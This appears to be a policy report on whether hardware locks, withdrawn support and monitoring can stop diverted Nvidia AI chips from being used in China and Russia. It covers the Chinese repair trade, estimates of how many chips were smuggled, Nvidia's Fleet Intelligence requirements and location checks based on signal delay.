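vGPU is also an example of a feature that Nvidia sells for its data-centre and professional cards but not for GeForce. Such a feature can be missing because software switches it off or because the card lacks the parts. The Tesla V100's great advantage in 64-bit arithmetic, for example, came from circuits that the GTX 1080 Ti mostly didn't have, and no change of driver could add them. Nvidia's special mining cards likewise had no display outputs. A maker can rely on missing parts more than on any lock, but it has to decide what to leave out before it manufactures the product, and the decision applies to every buyer.

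Under a scheme called Intel On Demand, Intel built extra circuits into some of its Xeon server processors for jobs such as moving data or speeding up databases. These circuits stayed off until the customer paid. Customers could pay once to activate a feature permanently or pay by usage, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Many in the industry objected to paying again for circuits inside a processor they had already bought.

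Intel offered the scheme on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons but not on the Xeon 6 that followed, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. TechSpot reported that Intel archived its public code on 10 November 2025, which ended development. Intel gave little explanation. TechRadar blamed customers' refusal to pay for disabled parts of a chip, and there is no public sign that anybody had broken the lock. A chipmaker with strong competitors may therefore have to give up a lock that works. Nvidia's customers have fewer alternatives, so Nvidia could probably impose more restrictions than Intel could.

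### What makes a lock hold

| Lock | Where it is | Could owners avoid it with old software? | Gain from defeating it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed under Nouveau, chips from 2014 to 2017 | Signed firmware | No, the chips had it from the start | Small, since Nvidia's own driver gave full speed | Still in place |
| Mining limiter | Driver, BIOS and chip | Yes, on cards shipped before mid-May 2021 | Dollars per card per day | Fully defeated after about a year |
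| vGPU permits | Driver | No, each virtual machine needs a current permit | The licence fee | Still in use, partly defeated |
| Intel On Demand | Processor | No, the features were off from the start | The activation fee | Intel gave it up |

These cases suggest that a lock lasts longer in firmware or silicon than in a driver. But the cases are few, and the locks that lasted were also the ones least worth breaking, so attackers' lack of incentive may explain their survival as much as the design does. Attackers would have much more to gain from unlocking AI accelerators. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a company that had smuggled in several thousand of them could spend millions on defeating a lock and still gain more than it spent. It might also have a government's help.

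The mining limiter is the closest comparison, and it failed even though it involved the chip, the BIOS and the driver. It is an imperfect guide because Nvidia left part of the work to a driver on the owner's computer. A restriction entirely in signed firmware would give an attacker less to tamper with. Petrie accepts that such a restriction would be open to physical attacks on the chip, but argues that these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. By contrast, one skilled person can develop a software attack that everyone else can copy for free.

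### Recognising a forbidden task

Limiting mining was also harder than checking a permit, because the limiter had to detect what the owner was doing with the card. Ethereum was an especially easy target, since every miner had to run the same published algorithm or the network would reject the result. Even so, Nvidia relied partly on indirect signs. Smith mentions checks for a slow connection to the rest of the computer and for the lack of a monitor, both typical of mining.

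The limiter also slowed the mining of Ethereum Classic, a much smaller currency with almost the same algorithm as Ethereum, its main target, but people could still mine some other currencies at full speed, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*. When the magazine tested an RTX 3080 Ti on Ethereum Classic, the driver without the limiter raised its hash rate by more than a third.

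AI work is much harder to classify. Training a model and using a finished one both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and so does a good deal of scientific computing. Firmware might distinguish them by how they use memory or how much data passes between chips. But AI developers, unlike miners, don't have to follow a fixed algorithm, and could rearrange their programs to look different, though this would slow them somewhat. The arithmetic also doesn't show what the work is for, since a hospital and a weapons laboratory could train models on molecules with nearly identical programs. If firmware misclassified permitted work as forbidden, it would slow down a legitimate customer.

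Inspecting customers' work would also conflict with confidential computing, which Nvidia sells as a feature of its recent accelerators. The processor and GPU together protect a customer's data and programs, even from the data centre's administrators. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the processor encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory with a separate key. Software elsewhere on the server therefore can't see the workload. Nvidia would have to inspect it from inside the protected area, and customers who pay for secrecy would have good reason to object.

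Petrie proposes a form of offline licensing in which the firmware would stop the chip after a licensed number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its operations. He chose clock cycles because all AI chips can keep track of them. He thinks this would probably be easier to build than the mining limiter, since the chip wouldn't need to distinguish between types of work. But that also means a thousand hours of weather forecasting would count the same as a thousand hours of forbidden research.

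The chip would check each licence by verifying its signature, much as it verifies its firmware at start-up. The people who issue the licences would make the difficult judgement about who may do what. A chip can detect some other conditions without inspecting programs. O'Gara and colleagues discuss limiting how many accelerators can connect to one another, which would restrict large training runs in particular. They also suggest that makers could benefit from knowing how customers use their chips, since some customers have linked large numbers of gaming cards to train AI in breach of Nvidia's terms.

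### The update problem

All of these restrictions have to reach the chip. Nvidia avoided this problem with its mining limiter by applying it only to new products. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*, the company confirmed that older cards would keep their full mining speed even with the new driver. The magazine thought slowing cards people might have bought for mining would have been unfair and could have had legal consequences. When Nvidia later fixed the limiter, the RTX 3060s it had already shipped could still use the faulty driver.

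A maker that wanted to restrict chips it had already sold would need the owners to install the restriction. Rollback protection can't force them to, because it only stops a chip from returning to older firmware after an update has raised the minimum version it accepts.

Petrie suggests several ways to get owners of existing accelerators to update their firmware. A government could order them to. If it lacked the power, BIS could make the update a condition of keeping "presumption of approval" status, which makes future chip purchases easier, or the maker could make it a condition of the warranty. Owners could then use attestation to prove that each chip had the new firmware and would no longer accept the old version. These measures might work well on a large cloud company that buys more chips every year, but they would do little to a company with diverted chips, which probably has no valid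 warranty and doesn't apply to BIS for anything.

Even that company may eventually want a new AI program that needs a newer version of CUDA, which in turn may need a newer driver. Nvidia delivers the management processor's firmware in the same package as the driver, so a single upgrade could add a restriction to both. The company would have to choose between the new program and an unrestricted chip, but it could put off the choice for as long as its old programs were good enough.

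Refusing updates doesn't protect an owner if the product already needs something from the maker to keep running. A vGPU customer who stops updating and cuts all contact will still run out of permits, and Nvidia could issue new ones only to customers who had installed its latest software. But a maker has to build in this dependence before the sale. The H100's ordinary data-centre driver doesn't have it, so an owner who is content with the installed software can ignore any restriction Nvidia adds later.

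## What happens to chips when the maker withdraws service?

Installed software keeps a working chip running but can't repair one that breaks. Nvidia argues that the need for repairs makes smuggled chips a bad purchase. In November 2025 its spokesman John Rizzo said, "we do not provide any support or repairs for restricted products", as Maruccia reported in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. Nvidia said much the same in March 2026 about servers that smugglers had allegedly diverted from the server builder Supermicro, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. In June its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders that data centres built from smuggled products were a dead end. He reasoned that an advanced AI data centre is one large system whose hardware, software and networking all need continuing support,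 according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026).

Nvidia almost certainly refuses to service restricted chips in China, since it can't legally repair them there. Its further claim that the chips are of little use without service is much harder to reconcile with the evidence.

### Who gets support from Nvidia

Nvidia records each customer's right to support in what it calls an entitlement. According to Nvidia's support guide, the entitlement has a start date, an end date and an activation key, and Nvidia uses it to identify the customer's account, the product and, where applicable, the serial number. When a chip fails, the customer opens a case. Nvidia starts a return only after an engineer has confirmed the entitlement and looked for the fault with the customer's help.

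Under the guide, Nvidia may terminate support when a product passes to another party. NVIDIA's *GPU Expert Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), which covers a support package Nvidia sells for its GPUs, ends support automatically on transfer. Customers on this package must also register the product's installation address, where applicable, and Nvidia has no duty to help anyone who hasn't completed registration. When they report a fault, they must supply whatever diagnostic information Nvidia reasonably needs.

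These checks are enough to turn away a buyer in China who asks in its own name, but they may not catch a front company in, say, Malaysia that bought the chips and support legally, then moved only the chips. The front company could report a fault as though the chip were still at the registered address and collect the replacement there. Nvidia might notice something odd in the diagnostic data, but it isn't publicly known how often it looks. Large-scale smugglers have reason to prepare for such checks. US prosecutors allege that smugglers in the Supermicro case used heat guns to swap serial numbers and set out dummy servers to fool auditors.

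Most people who hold diverted chips were probably never entitled to the maker's service, so the maker cannot withdraw it from them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the company's chips reached China "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Such a buyer has had no help from Nvidia since the chips arrived and has had to find it elsewhere.

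### China's repair trade

Around a dozen small companies in China repair Nvidia chips that Nvidia itself won't fix, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. That count comes from two of the companies, both in Shenzhen. They mainly repair H100s, which the US government banned from sale in China in September 2022, before the chip's launch. They also repair A100s, which had been on the market for more than two years when the ban came. Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China.

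One of the two firms had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It got so many orders that its owners set up a separate company, which repairs up to 500 AI chips a month. Its advertising shows a room for 256 servers, where staff simulate a customer's data centre to test repairs. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. The second firm rented out GPUs until it switched to repairs in 2025. It says it can repair up to 200 AI chips a month, and charges about a tenth of a chip's original price.

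These figures come from businesspeople who wouldn't give their names and had an interest in sounding busy. The figures leave out how often repairs fail. The work is mostly ordinary electronics repair: testing software, replacing fans and other broken parts, and tracing faults in circuit boards and memory. A repair shop probably can't save a chip whose silicon has failed, although it could use the rest of the board for parts.

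Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was a "nonstarter" technically and economically. The economic claim is doubtful, because an owner who can get a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars working again for $2,800 has no financial reason to throw it away.

### Evidence that diverted chips are running

Industry sources told Reuters that some H100s and A100s in China had been processing data around the clock for years, and that more of them were failing as a result. If so, the repair trade is evidence that owners have used their chips heavily without Nvidia's support.

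The Israeli security company Lava found more direct evidence in October 2026. Many data centres run DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool that reports the condition of each GPU to the owner's staff, and some leave it open to anyone on the internet. Lava examined these open monitors and found 32 B300s, from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation, at internet addresses in China. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* summarises reporting that the addresses belonged to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* adds that Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at Chinese addresses in all. Of these, 374 were Blackwell chips, mostly in groups of eight, as in AI servers, and 160 were gaming cards that Nvidia had made specifically for the Chinese market.

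This tool can report on a GPU only if the GPU is switched on and has a working driver, so the 32 B300s met both conditions. But Lava warned that an internet address doesn't prove where a machine is, because an owner elsewhere may route traffic through China. It also said it hadn't established any breach of export controls. A GPU that is on may also be idle, as nearly 60% of those in Lava's worldwide sample were when it looked.

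Purchase records show that Chinese institutions kept buying restricted chips years after the first ban. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records covering July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, usually as part of much larger contracts. Trade data for 2023 to 2025 also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so the true numbers are almost certainly higher. The Chinese military has been buying them too. WireScreen (2026) found more than 540 military and government procurement records that name a particular accelerator, though the records begin in 2019, before the ban. Procurement records can't show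 whether the chips worked, but buyers would probably have lost interest by 2026 if the earlier chips had been useless.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the best estimate of how much computing power smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. It puts the total at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate for the number of actual chips is lower, at about 466,000, because some are more powerful than an H100.

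Epoch made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up the chips in public smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it to allow for unnoticed smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, using journalists' interviews and earlier work by a Washington think tank. The first estimate had a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

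The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but they share some evidence and both depend on guesses. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The data also can't show how many of the chips still work. Customs records cited in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* offer some separate support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

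Epoch's median estimate is that diverted chips amount to about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. Nvidia says diversion is insignificant. After Lava's discovery, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved "less than one half of one percent" of controlled products, and that this was tiny compared with China's own computing power. But court cases include only smuggling that investigators have found and prosecutors have charged.

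Huang has also changed his account. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). At the hearing in December 2026 he said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (The Straits Times, *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*). He added that no company could stop it alone (KIOS, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*).

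Prices are further evidence against the claim that chips without the maker's support are a dead end. The Next Web reported that by June 2026 a B300 server cost roughly $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the US list price. Arrests had made the servers scarcer, which partly explains the price, but buyers were willing to pay it knowing they would get no support from Nvidia.

### How fast a cluster shrinks without repairs

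If a company had 1,000 diverted H100s and repaired none of them, and 9% of the chips still working failed each year, it would have 910 working chips after one year, 828 after two and 754 after three. Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years, so about three-quarters of the company's chips would still work when a lawful customer's warranty ran out.

The 9% is based on Meta's 2024 training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days, or roughly nine faults a year for every hundred chips. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so the rate of permanent failure may be lower.

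The industry sources in China were more pessimistic, telling Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on how heavily it is used and how well it is maintained. If these sources repair chips for a living, they mostly see ones that have broken, so their range may be too short for the average chip. The table applies both estimates to the same 1,000 chips, treating two and five years as average lifetimes and assuming that a chip's risk of failure doesn't change as it ages.

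| Assumption | Working after one year | Working after three years | Working after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of working chips fail each year | 910 | 754 | 624 |
| A chip lasts five years on average | 819 | 549 | 368 |
| A chip lasts two years on average | 607 | 223 | 82 |

Owners can get chips repaired. Without repairs, an owner whose chips lasted two years would be in serious trouble by the third. At Meta's failure rate, the company would lose 90 chips in the first year, and fixing all of them at the Shenzhen firm's top price would cost about $250,000. It would also be feasible, though expensive at grey-market prices, to buy about 1,330 chips at the start and have 1,000 left after three years without repairs.

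It is less clear whether the repair trade could maintain all the diverted chips in China. If 9% of 466,000 chips failed each year, the country would need about 3,500 repairs a month. The two Shenzhen firms claimed they could do 700 a month between them, so the other ten or so would each have to do about 280, which seems possible. If chips lasted only five years on average, the trade would need to do about twice as many repairs. This comparison is rough because the repair figures date from mid-2025, and many of the chips in Epoch's estimate were too new to have worn out.

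### Where the loss of service hurts more

Huang's argument is stronger for very large systems. When one chip failed during Meta's training run, the whole job had to stop and restart from a saved copy. A company training a large model therefore needs spare machines and engineers who can find faults quickly, which makes the chip maker's help valuable. A company that uses a finished model to answer customers' questions can usually switch off a broken server and keep the others running.

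Nvidia's newest machines also contain more chips. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips and 36 ordinary processors. At Meta's failure rate, the chance of all 72 chips surviving their first year is about one in 900, so the owner of a rack should expect to need repairs in that year. Many of the rack's parts, such as the switches that connect the chips, are specific to Nvidia's design. An owner with dozens of racks could take one apart for spares, but an owner with a single rack would have to buy the parts from someone else.

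Smugglers' customers seem to prefer simpler machines. Industry insiders told the Financial Times in 2025 that the B200 was popular partly because it was easier to maintain than the more complex Grace Blackwell systems, the family that includes these racks, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Ease of transport may matter just as much. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* cites sources who said that eight-GPU servers were smaller and easier to move secretly.

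In November 2026, Bloomberg found loan documents from Shanghai showing that a company had offered an Nvidia rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. The rack was at a data centre with links to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Bloomberg's reporters entered its serial number in a public warranty database and learned that GIGABYTE had built it. The documents don't show whether the rack was working, but a Chinese bank accepted it as security, which suggests that the bank expected it to keep some value without Nvidia's support.

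Losing security fixes matters most to an owner who lets outsiders use its chips. A laboratory that runs its own programs on a closed network can tolerate old flaws for a long time, but a cloud company has to worry that one customer will attack another. Nvidia's support contracts cover security patches, but a determined owner could still get some of them after a cut-off, because Ubuntu and others redistribute Nvidia's drivers. Owners can also protect themselves from some flaws without a patch. In October 2026 Lava disclosed a serious flaw in DCGM Exporter that let outsiders crash the monitoring, and Nvidia fixed it in version 4.8.2. An owner who couldn't get the new version could block outside access to the tool, which Lava recommended anyway.

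New AI software is a bigger problem. An owner who gets the latest CUDA through a third party still can't call on Nvidia's engineers when a new program runs slowly or crashes on a large cluster. Chinese AI companies seem to be coping. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told AFP that they were "still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models", according to The Straits Times. But some of them rented the chips from data centres abroad, where the operator may well have had Nvidia's full support, so Su's statement is weaker evidence about chips inside China.

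Lawful owners eventually lose new software too. Nvidia dropped support for the V100 from new versions of CUDA in 2025, about eight years after the chip's launch. Owners can still run their V100s with older drivers and the AI software that works with them. If Nvidia treats the H100 the same way, it will release compatible drivers until around 2030. A company that diverted H100s in 2023 would by then have used them for about seven years.

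Old chips can also stay valuable for longer than their makers plan. According to Tom's Hardware, demand for AI computing had tripled the price of servers with A100s, then five years old, by October 2026. When new chips are scarce or forbidden, an owner has more reason to pay for repairs and put up with old software.

### Russia after 2022

Intel, AMD and Nvidia stopped selling to Russia within days of one another in March 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, and Nvidia closed its Russian office that October. Computers already in Russia kept working because their processors could run without the makers' approval.

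Intel also blocked driver downloads from Russian internet addresses. Russian users could get round the block by using a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, or by copying the files from somebody else. Intel reopened the downloads in early 2023 and said that access to drivers was part of its warranty obligations. The episode suggests that withholding software has little effect when everyone else can download it for free. It also shows that a maker may owe service to customers who bought its products lawfully before a cut-off, which isn't an issue with smuggled chips.

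The halt in sales probably mattered more, but it didn't end the trade either. Nvidia's support terms still list Russia among the destinations that need permission. In October 2026 a Chinese reseller nevertheless advertised 80 servers with eight B300s each, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. The reseller said the servers were in Malaysia and could reach Russia through Hong Kong. WireScreen, which found the advertisement, couldn't confirm that the reseller had ever delivered a restricted chip. If it did deliver the servers to Russia, the buyer would get no help from Nvidia and would presumably depend on the same kind of independent repairers as buyers in China.

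### Why ASML's customers depend on it more

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. It is the only supplier of the most advanced kind, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to export those to China. But Chinese factories have bought hundreds of its older machines, and ASML's engineers help keep them running. Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought in about €6.5 billion of ASML's €28.3 billion revenue in 2024.

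Governments have restricted this service but never stopped it completely. When the United States tightened its rules in October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop helping customers in China. Two American equipment makers, Lam Research and KLA, withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips. In 2024 the US government pressed the Netherlands to further restrict ASML's servicing in China. Yangtze Memory stayed in production, so withdrawing engineers doesn't necessarily close a factory, but the company had other suppliers and ASML's non-American staff could still work in China. The effect of ASML withdrawing all its engineers and parts from a country at once is still unknown.

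ASML would have more power over its installed machines by withdrawing service than Nvidia has over its installed chips, mainly because a lithography machine needs regular correction. The machine has to align each layer of a circuit with the last to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), but its moving stages and lenses drift and its light source wears out. Engineers often use ASML's own software and tools to measure and correct it. Without this maintenance, the factory would probably produce more defective chips well before the machine broke down. An accelerator has few moving parts apart from its cooling, and its results usually don't get worse with age.

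The owner of a chip factory also can't spread the risk as easily as an owner of accelerators can. A factory may have only a few dozen lithography machines, and every wafer has to pass through them many times, so losing one can slow the whole production line. A company with 1,000 accelerators loses a thousandth of its computing power when one fails. It can keep spares, or have a broken chip repaired in Shenzhen for a few thousand dollars. No comparable repair trade exists for the most complex parts of ASML's machines, which come from a few specialised suppliers such as the German lens maker Zeiss.

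Finally, ASML knows where its machines are. Each one fills a large room, takes months to install and needs visits from specialists, so a factory can hardly use one in secret for long while ASML maintains it. Nvidia sells far more chips than ASML sells machines, through several layers of resellers, and may never hear from the final owner. A rack of 72 chips is more like an ASML machine than a single H100 is, because it is harder to move and needs more skilled care. But its owner can still run it without a visit from Nvidia and take spare parts from a second rack.

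## How do makers use supply, partner status and monitoring?

Nvidia spent much of 2026 trying to find out where its products are and who uses them, which ASML already knows about its own. It attached conditions to new orders, including some about chips from earlier orders. Nvidia has publicly confirmed only some of these conditions. The Financial Times and Bloomberg reported the rest, citing unnamed sources.

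### A shorter list of buyers

Nvidia started by approving fewer companies. By mid-July 2026 it had drawn up a list of approved buyers in Asia, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*, which summarises the Financial Times. It looked more closely at customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, the countries that had come up most often in two years of diversion cases. More than half of its previous customers, especially neoclouds, failed the initial review and lost their approval. They could make changes and reapply, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. Reuters could not verify the report. The figure counts customers rather than chips, so the effect on sales may have been small if the rejected companies were small.

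Vetting buyers in advance is useful against shell companies, because a company that exists to make a single purchase doesn't care whether Nvidia will sell to it again. An established neocloud does care, but it may still be tempted to resell. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. A neocloud that resold 100 racks at that price would gain about $220 million. The threat of losing future supply will deter it only if future orders are worth more to it than the gain from reselling, and if Nvidia has a reasonable chance of discovering the resale.

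Nvidia can also vet only the companies it knows about. A rejected buyer can try to get chips from an approved one, and Huang has described chips reaching China through several resales.

### A cap on Chinese customers

On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had also required its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*. The FT's five sources said the rule applied only to future contracts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Nvidia's sales staff and regional managers had been passing it on by word of mouth since the summer, and two sources said it covered customers worldwide.

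Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that US policy encourages clouds to build on American infrastructure and "to win business everywhere they can", which is hard to reconcile with a cap on Chinese customers.

The cap limits who can use a chip, which tracking the chip's location can't do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, separates checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip will pass any check of its location. The Commerce Department's new remote-access rules also limit who can use the chip, but the cap still lets Chinese companies buy up to 49% of a provider's services.

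It is unclear what the 51% measures. TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue, and most other reports as a share of services. Suppose Chinese customers use 45% of a neocloud's chips but pay 50% more per hour than everyone else. They would then provide 55% of its revenue, so the neocloud would comply with a rule about services but break a rule about revenue. It is also unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

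A neocloud might be able to comply by growing. If Chinese customers rent 8,000 of its 10,000 chips, it could keep renting them all 8,000 by adding about 6,300 chips for other customers. Nvidia would sell more chips, and Chinese companies would have as much computing power as before. But the neocloud would have to find those other customers. One provider in Singapore told the Financial Times that this had become difficult outside America, and that the rule would "definitely hurt business" if Nvidia enforced it strictly.

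Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators now have to track how much of their business is Chinese. Nvidia would probably have to rely on the figures they give it. Because the rule is unwritten, Nvidia would struggle to enforce it in court, but it can still turn down orders. It can also more easily treat one customer more leniently than another without anybody noticing.

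### Monitoring becomes compulsory

In December 2025, Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as an optional service that would help chip owners spot overheating, wasted power and failing parts. By early November 2026, Bloomberg's sources were saying that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Participation remained voluntary for other customers, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

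Nvidia announced a broader requirement on 30 November, saying it aimed to "combat smuggling and diversion". Neoclouds outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence to show which chips they have, and where, when BIS audits them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to "some" overseas providers, while TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes it as applying to non-American neoclouds in general. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia gave no start date or method for checking locations during an audit. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still at their authorised sites.

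Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the world total. Epoch AI's figures for diverted chips imply that the total was about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 100,000 GPUs would be about 0.5% of that if they were all H100s, or perhaps 1% if they were newer chips.

The requirement will increase this share, but buyers other than neoclouds might also divert chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. A rule for cloud companies would not have applied to that company.

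### What Fleet Intelligence records

To use Fleet Intelligence, the owner installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server with GPUs. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so owners can check what it collects. The owner then creates an enrolment token, a temporary password that the agent uses to connect to Nvidia's cloud service. The server appears on the owner's online dashboard within about five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*.

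The agent then sends telemetry, a stream of readings such as each GPU's temperature, power use and workload. The agent is read-only, so it can't change the server's settings. The service is free, and Nvidia's *fleet intelligence agent* documentation says the agent uses less than 1% of the processor's capacity. An honest neocloud therefore has little practical reason to refuse, although it may not want its supplier to know so much about its business.

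Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation on Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin, once a day or whenever the owner asks. A separate Nvidia service compares each GPU's signed report with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Owners can enrol Hopper chips such as the H100, but Nvidia doesn't offer attestation for them through Fleet Intelligence. For those chips, the record depends on what the software agent on the owner's server reports, and an owner who altered the agent might be able to make it report H100s that aren't there.

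The location record is even weaker. Owners sort their servers into "compute zones", which can stand for data centres, states or countries. According to the guide, each server starts out unassigned and the owner chooses its zone. An owner could therefore assign a server in Shanghai to a zone called Malaysia.

Attestation alone would not expose the lie, because a valid signature proves which chip produced the reply but not where that chip was. A front company in Malaysia could set up a computer that forwarded each request to a chip in China and returned the genuine reply. Nvidia may have other evidence of location that the guide doesn't describe.

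Accounts also conflict over who receives the data. According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, Fleet Intelligence doesn't provide data directly to Nvidia. But Nvidia says the agent streams its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, which will gather anonymous fault data from all its users. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. These statements could all be true if Nvidia stores the records but its staff need a customer's permission to look at them. It is unclear how this would work for customers who have to take part.

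Owners also have some control over the evidence. They can change how long the service keeps their data, which is 365 days by default, or run the agent offline so that it writes its readings to local files and sends nothing out. An auditor who wanted a reliable history would have to set a minimum retention period and require the agent to stay connected.

### What a missing chip would reveal

Fleet Intelligence can find a chip only if its holder installs the agent, and a company with diverted chips has a strong reason not to. When the service was optional, Jacobs thought it was unlikely to be a meaningful control on smuggling because operators could decline to take part. Declining is now harder for a neocloud that needs more chips from Nvidia, but someone who already has diverted chips can still do it.

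The software can, however, reveal that a chip is missing from where it should be. If a neocloud bought 10,000 accelerators and only 9,000 report, it has to explain the other 1,000. Investigators then know whom to ask and, if the sales records include serial numbers, which chips to look for. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that location checks would identify smuggled devices and the exporters and later holders involved, and help measure the scale of the trade. The checks wouldn't recover the chips, but BIS could investigate the buyer and Nvidia could stop supplying it.

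Chips also stop reporting for innocent reasons. At the failure rate in Meta's training run, about 900 of the neocloud's 10,000 chips would fail in a year, or two or three a day. Others might be in storage or on a server that had lost its connection. A dishonest owner could divert a few chips at a time and claim that they had broken. Nvidia would have a record of a faulty chip returned under warranty, but not of one that the owner claimed to have thrown away.

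Chips may also disappear before anyone installs the agent. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say smugglers sent the real servers onward after inspections. A deadline for every chip to report after delivery would make this harder, but Nvidia has not publicly set one.

### Measuring distance by delay

A reliable location check needs evidence that the owner can't simply type in or pass on. The most popular proposal relies on the speed of light. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes.

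Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. In general, the maximum distance is the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time.

A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy or the cable may take an indirect route. An owner can therefore make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method can show that a chip isn't in China, but not exactly where it is. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that the method was much less precise than GPS but precise enough to help enforce export controls. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are too weak to reach chips inside data centres and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is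 the new export control battleground*.

How quickly a chip must reply depends on how close the site is to China. The table uses approximate straight-line distances and assumes a landmark in the same city as the chip. The last column allows for radio links, whose signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

| Where the chip should be | Nearest part of mainland China | Fastest reply from there by fibre | Fastest reply from there by radio |
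|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Tokyo | 1,100 km | 11 ms | 7 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |

A reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that a chip supposed to be in Singapore wasn't in mainland China. For a chip supposed to be in Tokyo, the same reply would prove this only if the holder had no connection faster than fibre. A chip supposed to be in Hanoi would have to reply in about a millisecond, which leaves very little time for network equipment to forward the message or for the chip to compute its signature. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance by fibre. A landmark inside the data centre might solve the problem of network delay, but somebody would have to make sure nobody moved it.

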